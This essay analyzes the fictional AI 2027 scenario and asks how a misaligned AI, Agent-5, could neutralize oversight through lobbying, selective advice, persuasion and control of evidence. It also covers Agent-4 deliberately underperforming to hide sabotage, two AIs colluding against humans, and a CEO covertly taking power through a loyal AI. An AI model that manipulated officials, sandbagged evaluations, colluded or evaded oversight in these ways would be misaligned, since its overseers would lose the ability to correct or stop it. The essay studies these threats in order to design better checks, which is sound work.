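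Slanted advice is harder to spot than a lie, because every adviser leaves things out. A few critics in the story notice that Agent-5 seems to underplay the case for actions that would hurt it, but the evidence is circumstantial. Officials could gather better evidence by putting the same questions to Agent-5 and to a rival company's model, then checking whether Agent-5's omissions always lean the same way. Chats with an AI can also be recorded, which private conversations with lobbyists usually aren't, but someone would need permission to read the transcripts, and many of them would contain classified information.

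Agent-5 might arrange a deal by telling an official that a certain senator wants something and would probably support his agenda in return. Washington has always had go-betweens, but Agent-5 talks to both sides for hours a day and knows what each would accept. Telling them different stories would be risky because they could compare notes, but if it is honest with both, there is little to expose. An investigator might discover that it trades favors, but that is part of the lobbying OpenBrain wants it to do.

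A member of Congress who refuses to use Agent-5 keeps her seat at least until the next election, but a White House aide who writes his own memos could lose the President's attention within weeks to a colleague who uses it. Agent-5 can therefore weaken the most independent people in government by helping their competitors, without having to persuade the holdouts themselves. Nobody would find a plot behind the aide's loss of influence, because he really did take longer to produce his memos.

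Blackmail is the least important of the five, and *AI 2027* qualifies it with a "maybe." A single victim who went to the FBI could provide the clear evidence of wrongdoing that OpenBrain's safety staff never had.

### As good as a typical lobbyist

*AI 2027* leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, but it doesn't depict one that can. A note refers skeptics to the AI Box experiment, a game in which one person plays an AI trying to get out of confinement and another plays its guard. The guard only has to keep refusing, yet some guards have given in. This is weak evidence of how officials would respond, because the guards were playing a game.

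AI 2027 also makes a more modest claim, that the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist. This claim is easier to test than most of the scenario because political scientists have measured what lobbyists achieve.

To avoid studying only famous victories, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, picked lobbying organizations at random from official disclosure reports, with more active organizations more likely to be picked. They asked a lobbyist at each for the last federal issue he or she had worked on, which gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

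The side with more resources won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on how the researchers measured resources. "We were all shocked," Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors. Defending an existing policy helped much more than having more resources. Policy changed on only 30 to 40 percent of the issues.

Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the weak effect of money mainly to competition. When a powerful group pushes for something, its opponents organize too, and rich and poor groups are often on the same side. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large gap in resources between the sides. On those issues, richer defenders of existing policy kept it six times out of seven, while richer challengers won a change five times out of twelve.

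Lobbying may still work despite these results. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a small top tier of interest groups does influence which policies pass, even though total spending on the two sides cancels out. A Cato Institute review notes that money also guarantees a chance to take part. OpenBrain would surely belong to the top tier, and Agent-5 is present in every important office.

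Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's 2006 article "Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy" describes lobbying as help rather than persuasion. Members of Congress care about far more issues than they have time for, so lobbyists give them research, political intelligence and draft text. The help goes mostly to members who already agree with the lobbyist, and it lets them do more of what they already wanted to do. The findings of Baumgartner and colleagues fit this account, since about 40 percent of the advocates they identified were government officials, many working alongside outside lobbyists.

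Agent-5 would give officials in Washington more help with their work than they have ever had, and it could choose which work to help with most. A senator who worries about ten things, one of them AI, might get excellent help with nine and only adequate help with a bill to shut Agent-5 down, so she would probably finish the other nine first.

### What Agent-5 needs from Washington

A typical lobbyist could not have won over the angry Congress of October 2027, because lobbying rarely converts determined opponents, and these had a frightening newspaper story to support their case.

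Agent-5 is already running, so it wins if the people who hold the checks do nothing, even if it never persuades them. The President also wants to keep it, and policies are harder to change when the administration defends them. In the statistical model that Baumgartner and colleagues fitted to the policy issues they studied, people seeking a change had about a 24 percent chance of getting at least a modest one within two years if the administration wasn't defending the existing policy, and a 6 percent chance if it was. The administration actively defended existing policy on 18 issues, and only one of those policies changed significantly within two years, a much longer period than the two months or so that Agent-5 has to hold out.

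The 6 percent is too low for the autumn of 2027, because an AI that its own makers suspect of plotting is not a typical lobbying issue, and Congress has overcome determined Presidents before, as it did over Cambodia. Still, the comparison supports the claim in *AI 2027* for the months that matter most. Even the most important lobbying in the race ending is done by people. In November, OpenBrain's leaders, not Agent-5, talk the President out of a treaty with China.

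The claim is less convincing for 2028, when Agent-5 wants change and has to overcome the generals' discomfort with taking humans out of the loop. Presidential support would help here too. In the same research, an existing policy's chance of surviving two years fell from 88 to 29 percent when the administration wanted to change it. An ordinary lobbyist who exaggerated China's weapons to sell his own would face competitors and intelligence analysts with reasons to correct him. But Agent-5 offers to do the military's intelligence analysis as well, so it could end up assessing the threat while also selling the defense against it.

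Agent-5's position also removes much of the competition that limits ordinary lobbyists' power. Human lobbyists work for one side, and the other side hires its own. By the end of 2027, a cabinet secretary and the committee chair investigating her may both be asking Agent-5 what to do next. Even a lobbyist of ordinary skill would be far more powerful if he advised everyone at once. *AI 2027* is probably right that Agent-5 needs little political genius, but it needs this access, which it gets by being useful.

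### Experiments on persuasion

AI models are already better than expert humans at persuading people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June, since revised, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

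The human persuaders could win bonuses. The best in each group could win up to £1,000, except among the randomly chosen members of the public. The AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control chat | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
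| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, and the other leads come from pooled data. The coaching let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

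In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached group. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier set of experiments, found that methods that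 made AI models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

These experiments can't show how a senator would respond to Agent-5. The participants heard from only one persuader, with nobody arguing the other side, and faced no consequences for changing their minds. A senator has opponents who would gladly expose a false claim and aides who could check it before she voted. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue.

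Senators also usually have months to think, and the effects faded over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

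Agent-5 could renew its effect every day, however, because its users keep coming back. The experiments didn't test what happens when the same AI works on the same person for weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. But Agent-5 talks to officials through a video avatar, and people can't listen as fast as they can skim text. Some of the AI's advantage over the debaters might disappear in conversation, unless Agent-5 follows up with a long memo.

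The results make it plausible that Agent-5 could argue as well as a lobbyist. They are weaker evidence that it could control Washington, because lobbyists seldom win by changing an opponent's mind. Even if clever arguments never swayed officials, Agent-5 could still write their speeches and find them allies.

### A chief executive who takes power

A human could use the same kind of adviser to take control. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes this in a scenario for the AI Futures Project that uses OpenBrain and the pace of *AI 2027*. In Kastner's scenario, the company knows how to give its AIs the goals it wants, but outsiders still can't check what those goals are.

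In the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's CEO fears that the government will push him aside. He has a private copy of Agent-3 that refuses nothing and keeps no logs. He pretends to investigate spies so that a few obedient employees will give him the access he lacks, and Agent-3 secretly trains its successor to be loyal to him. An Oversight Committee formed later that year takes away his special privileges, but by then the AI it supervises already works for him. When other Committee members think about seizing power, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.

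Agent-5 then helps every ambitious person in the country with speeches and strategy, but it helps the CEO and his allies a little more. It sabotages his rivals at important moments and adjusts social media in his favor. An ally wins the presidency in 2028 and makes the CEO a special adviser, and the CEO gradually replaces the President's other advisers with his own people. AI Futures Project staff put the chance of a CEO becoming dictator in this general way at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AIs don't themselves take over.

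The CEO's plot would leave evidence that Agent-5's own takeover in *AI 2027* doesn't, because a person would benefit from it. Reporters and prosecutors know how to look for who benefits, and they could notice one man's friends filling the White House. In the race ending, the President, the generals and OpenBrain all seem to be getting what they want, while the real winner is Agent-5, a program nobody thinks of as ambitious. AI Futures Project points out that the CEO himself couldn't tell from the outside whether an AI was loyal to him or using him for its own ends, and hopes this might discourage anyone from trying.

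The CEO's plot also requires much more political skill from Agent-5 than the race ending does. In the race ending, Agent-5 mostly has to keep a few powerful people from changing their minds. In the CEO's plot, it has to change millions of minds to make OpenBrain's CEO the most admired man in the country, even though the company is unpopular in *AI 2027*, with net favorability falling toward minus 40 percent in 2027.

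### Whether political skill has a limit

*AI 2027* says Agent-5 is much better at politics than the best humans, but some skeptics doubt that an AI could be. Intelligence helps most when the relevant information is visible, as in chess, but politics depends on facts that nobody writes down, such as what a senator promised a donor or which colleague she can't forgive. Politics is also harder to practice than chess, since an AI can play a million games in a day but the country holds a presidential election only once every four years. And politicians trust people who have taken risks for them, while Agent-5 has no seat to risk by casting an unpopular vote.

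*AI 2027* partly accepts this. It says in a note that even in mid-2028 Agent-5 has only a few months of real experience in most professions, and that some humans are still better at a few niche skills. Agent-5 makes up for this by learning quickly and thinking hard about every decision.

Officials confide in Agent-5, which gives it facts it would otherwise lack. A human lobbyist might know 50 offices well, but Agent-5 runs as 400,000 copies with a shared memory, so the group would be formidable even if each copy had only ordinary skill. It doesn't need old friendships either, because it can suggest that an official call one of her own friends. Kastner adds that the copies could influence people across the internet with messages tailored to each person, and that social media already shapes many people's opinions.

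The skeptics are most likely to be right about December 2027, when Agent-5 has known most of these officials for only a few weeks. *AI 2027* says Agent-5 will need a few months to learn everything important happening in the government. But in December it only needs officials not to act, and it has had those months by the time it needs generals to hand over weapons.

Suppose the skeptics are right that subtle influence can improve the odds of an outcome by a factor of ten at most. A CEO who starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruling the world would then have a chance of about 1 percent, and his plot would almost certainly fail. But if there is already an 80 percent chance that nobody stops Agent-5 before the end of 2027, the odds are 4 to 1, and the same influence would raise them to 40 to 1, or a chance of about 98 percent that Agent-5 keeps running.

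## Which check would be hardest to neutralize

Agent-5 gains influence by being useful, so it has the least influence over people who can do their jobs without it. But it can also neutralize a check without winning over its members, by depriving them of something they need, such as evidence or access. For example, a judge who has never spoken to Agent-5 can't rule against it unless someone brings her a case.

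The table compares the checks in early December 2027, when officials have just begun to consult Agent-5. The last column gives the smallest group that Agent-5 would have to win over to keep the check from working. The table omits voters because they can't act until November 2028.

| Check | Does it have independent evidence? | Can its members do without Agent-5? | Can it compel a halt? | Can it act within weeks? | Whom must Agent-5 win over? |
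|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Not since the quick fixes in October | Partly, but they need other AIs to run experiments | No | Yes | A few executives |
| Press | Only from a source | Yes | No | Yes | The few people who could be sources |
| Congress | Only from witnesses | Most members can, but their leaders already use it | Yes, with the President or two-thirds of each chamber | Rarely | A handful of leaders |
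| State attorneys general | Only what they can subpoena | Yes | Only through a court | They can start to | Dozens of officials |
| Federal judges | Only what the two sides bring | Yes | Yes, if higher courts agree | Yes, with a temporary order | Five Supreme Court justices |
| Oversight Committee | Not since November | No | Yes | Yes, in an afternoon | About half of its ten members |
| Outside evaluators | Yes, if they get in | Yes | No | Yes, if they are already inside | The executives who control access |
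| China | Some, from its own researchers | Yes | Only by treaty or force | Only by force | Its leaders, or its own AI |

No check has a good answer to all five questions.

### Judges, reporters and evaluators

A federal judge can't lose her job to a rival who uses Agent-5, because she serves for life and doesn't face elections. She would keep her job even if she took three weeks to write an opinion by hand, and Congress can't cut her pay. District courts also assign most cases at random, so Agent-5 wouldn't know in advance which of more than 600 judges to win over. A judge who hopes for a seat on a higher court does have competitors, and Agent-5 could help them, but such promotions usually take months.

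Judges are therefore probably the hardest officials in Washington to win over. But they are easy to keep from acting, because they need a plaintiff and proof. If nobody outside OpenBrain ever had good evidence against Agent-5, it could neutralize the whole judiciary without influencing any judge. The press has the same weakness, since it is too dispersed to capture but depends on sources.

Outside evaluators can produce evidence themselves, and each new test they design is another that Agent-4 may fail to anticipate. In September 2027, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to look for sabotage by adding noise to the model, so it also deliberately does badly on some unrelated tasks to make its poor alignment work look normal. But it has to guess which tasks the researchers will use for comparison, and Kokotajlo and Lifland write that it guesses wrong.

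But evaluators need access, and OpenBrain controls it. In *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee expects future oversight to rely on outside audits and wants more evaluators working inside companies. The employee warns that anything short of publishing all the research would make it harder to know whether people can trust these systems.

A court with its own expert would be much harder to neutralize than a court or an outside evaluator alone. Federal judges can appoint their own experts and order one side to let the other inspect its systems. An expert with a court order wouldn't need OpenBrain's permission, and could help the judge assess the two sides' competing claims. Somebody would still have to sue, though, and the government could argue that the evidence was a state secret.

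### China and its AI

China has its own AI researchers, models and datacenters, and no one in Beijing asks Agent-5 for advice. China's General Secretary offers a pause treaty in November 2027, partly because Chinese safety researchers' case for misalignment frightens him. His diplomats had already raised arms control in August, without success.

Americans have an obvious reason to discount his warning. He would want a pause whether or not the AIs were dangerous, because DeepCent is three months behind and he fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow his government. But *AI 2027* doesn't say that the President disbelieves him, and OpenBrain's argument that America is winning works even on someone who believes the warning.

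China could have made the warning more useful by publishing its researchers' methods. American scientists could then have asked to run the same tests on Agent-4 instead of having to trust Beijing. This might not have changed the President's mind, but it would have given Congress and the press something they could check.

China could also use force. It could invade Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips in the scenario, but Agent-5 already has the chips it runs on. A cyberattack would have to get past Agent-4, which defends OpenBrain's network. American cyberattacks on DeepCent in February 2027 do no serious damage, even against much weaker defenders. China could also fire missiles, but a war between nuclear powers might kill more people than any other check could save. Still, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that Agent-5 moves slowly partly because humans have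 nuclear weapons and a physical advantage, and might be able to stop it for good.

In early 2028, China also stops being an independent check. Its AI, DeepCent-2, works out what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same in Agent-5's place. The two have somewhat different goals, but they agree to help each other against the humans. China's AIs then give Chinese leaders the same case for a military buildup that Agent-5 gives American generals.

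DeepCent-2 has the best information of any potential check in the story and no reason to share it. This is a problem for any plan to have one AI inspect another, because the inspection is much less useful if the second AI is also misaligned and can make a deal with the first. A weaker model that can't communicate with Agent-5 would be a safer inspector, though it would understand less.

A treaty could avoid relying on what any AI reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China limit the computing power used to train AIs, and verify compliance by tracking chips and how each side uses them. Inspectors can count chips without knowing an AI's goals. According to the paper, the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but more capable AIs or new ways of developing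 them could weaken it.

### When every check relies on the same evidence

The United States has many checks on power, so it might seem that one of them would be bound to work. Suppose there are five, each with a 30 percent chance of stopping Agent-5, and that the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. All five would then fail only 17 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent:

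1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

Now suppose that half the time, all five rely on evidence that Agent-5 has corrupted, and therefore all fail. The chance of at least one success falls to 42 percent:

0.5 × 0.83 = 0.42

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The Fukushima nuclear plant had 13 backup generators, but in March 2011 a single tsunami disabled all but one of the working ones.

One way to improve the odds is to give a single check its own evidence, so that it still has a 30 percent chance of succeeding when the other four fail. The other is to raise each check's chance from 30 to 50 percent while all five continue to share their evidence.

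| | Evidence corrupted half the time | Evidence corrupted nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Five checks at 30 percent | 42% | 8% |
| The same five, one with its own evidence | 57% | 35% |
| Five checks at 50 percent, all sharing evidence | 48% | 10% |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the comparison doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If the shared evidence is corrupt half the time, even five perfect checks would succeed only half the time. In this example, giving one check its own evidence is better than strengthening all five when the chance of corruption is above about 31 percent, and worse when it is lower.

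Besides relying on the same evidence, Congress, the courts and most regulators need the executive branch to carry out their orders, so a President who refused could defeat several of them at once. Giving an evaluator its own laboratory wouldn't prevent this.

### Before and after officials rely on Agent-5

In September and October 2027, before Agent-5 exists, the people who found the evidence against Agent-4 can still present it themselves. The chance that all the evidence is corrupt is still fairly low, so ordinary improvements to the checks are worth making. The Committee is the most promising check at this stage because it can act immediately and is only two votes short of doing so.

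By December the Committee may be the worst place to look for help, because almost everything it knows about Agent-5 comes from Agent-5. The same is true of the cabinet and the leaders of Congress. The right-hand column of the table suggests that more votes, hearings or authority would achieve little without a separate source of evidence.

One such source might be a copy of Agent-4 saved in September, before OpenBrain's quick fixes. The company keeps old versions, since its researchers question several of them in the slowdown ending. An expert could test the September copy on computers that neither Agent-4 nor Agent-5 could reach. If the copy was scheming, a judge would have good reason to distrust Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed, even if nobody could understand Agent-5 itself.

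Once officials rely on Agent-5, the hardest existing check to neutralize is probably a court with its own expert and an old copy of Agent-4. The court would have to act quickly. Agent-4 could tamper with the saved copies, so someone would have to take one off the network before Agent-4 had a reason to alter it, which would be much easier to arrange in October than in December.

### A halt that takes effect unless someone renews it

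The emergency shutdown system for datacenters works only if someone detects suspicious behavior, so Agent-5 can defeat it by never looking suspicious. A different rule would shut the model down on fixed dates unless a particular group voted to keep it running. Nobody would have to detect anything, and Agent-5 would have to win a vote each time to stay on, instead of only preventing a vote to shut it down.

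Footnote 48 describes Congress as slow and divided. If Agent-5 needed Congress's permission every few months to keep running, delay and disagreement would work against it, because it would be shut down if Congress failed to agree. Agent-5 would also lose the advantage that lobbyists have when they defend an existing policy, since the default would be a shutdown.

Surveillance powers have expired without anyone having to win a vote to end them. The law the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk lapsed on June 1, 2015, because the Senate failed to renew it before its expiry date. Congress passed a reformed version the next day. In March 2020 the same powers expired again because the House, the Senate and the President couldn't agree, and they stayed expired for years.

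Other renewals have become routine. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and Presidents have renewed it every year since with only a signature. The White House could do the same for Agent-5 if the decision were the President's alone.

He might also argue that the rule didn't apply. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a President who sends forces into hostilities must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation or extends the deadline. When the deadline passed during the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration said the operation didn't amount to "hostilities" under the law and continued it for months without Congress's authorization. OpenBrain reads the word "deployment" in a similarly narrow way.

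When the White House created the Oversight Committee in October 2027, it could have added a renewal rule to its contract with OpenBrain. If permission to use Agent-4 had expired after 30 days, the Committee would have had to vote again in November, after China's offer made a treaty more plausible. If the contract had also named the model, permission for Agent-4 wouldn't have covered Agent-5.

But a Committee jubilant about Agent-5 would probably have renewed its permission, because a renewal rule protects against delay and division, not against false evidence. The rule would work much better if renewal also required a favorable report from evaluators who didn't use OpenBrain's models. If Agent-5 blocked their work, they couldn't write a favorable report, and the model would shut down. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends reports at regular intervals, which would have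 a similar advantage, since managers would receive information without anyone having to raise an alarm first.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also written as a story, recommended Plan A. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would first find an estimated 98.5 percent of the world's AI chips and move them to datacenters that both could inspect. The Project estimates that a secret program using the rest would need more than ten years to become dangerous.

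The first four proposals below are the four main principles of the plan Kokotajlo described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The last two come from the plan's safety measures and a list of smaller steps that governments could take now.

| Proposal | The weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Forbid rapid bursts of progress in which AIs do the research | Humans lose their last chance at most three months after the leak |
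| Publish almost everything about frontier AI research | Only people in the silo can see the evidence |
| Let companies in several countries catch up | Powerful people in Washington all rely on the same AI |
| Let each country destroy the other's new datacenters if the deal fails | Almost nobody outside the executive branch can force a halt |
| Have independently trained AIs monitor each other | Agent-4 helps to monitor its own successor |
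| Protect whistleblowers | OpenBrain removes staff who might speak out |

Publishing the research would do most to prevent all the checks from failing for the same reason. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights," the numbers that make up a trained model. The Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* would also let anyone rent computers inside the research datacenters and run experiments on unfinished models. Outside evaluators could then test models without a company's permission, and a plaintiff could get evidence without a leak.

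According to the same plan, officials now have to rely on experts at the companies they regulate, who have a conflict of interest. Rival companies could check each other's work, but they would all be biased against industry-wide rules. A small team of government auditors would be easier to outwit than the public, because someone trying to cheat couldn't predict what thousands of outsiders would look for. An AI that has to guess how people will test it, as Agent-4 did, would have the same problem.

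A drawback of openness is that secret projects could use the published research. The Project very roughly estimates that 67 percent of new algorithms would leak under this plan, compared with 47 percent if auditors worked inside a secure site and published edited reports. It accepts the extra leaks because it considers bad regulation a bigger danger than secret projects.

Published records are also useless if nobody can understand them, as is the case at OpenBrain by November 2027. Plan A therefore pauses AI development in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts and people can still read the AIs' reasoning. Until then, the two countries jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities. This is close to a halt that needs renewal, because neither country can raise the limit alone. If researchers still can't align the AIs, the pause can continue indefinitely.

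Stopping at that level would also make it safer for AIs to monitor each other. DeepCent-2 is already somewhat superhuman when it makes its deal with Agent-5, and nobody can follow what the two are doing. Having different makers wouldn't by itself stop AIs from conspiring, but they would find it harder if they thought in readable English.

If China could destroy American datacenters, it could stop an American AI without the President's consent. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new datacenters. Or they could build in third countries, with American datacenters in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without bloodshed. But either arrangement would cover only datacenters built after the deal, and its purpose would be to punish cheating. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that each side could destroy the other's computers only if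 it were willing to lose its own, and that the deal has no real decision procedures. Someone would still have to decide that an AI was dangerous enough to justify using this power.

The plan's authors see a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt it or something like it. Even if they did, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. The story also depends on an American government that makes only good decisions. The team had a similar problem with the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to write a version that gave humans more than two or three months to solve alignment, but couldn't make the politics realistic.

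Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. In the scenario, DeepCent depends on a stolen American model and American secrets until August 2027. If Kokotajlo is right, OpenBrain's leaders were wrong to assume that China would gain any time they gave up.
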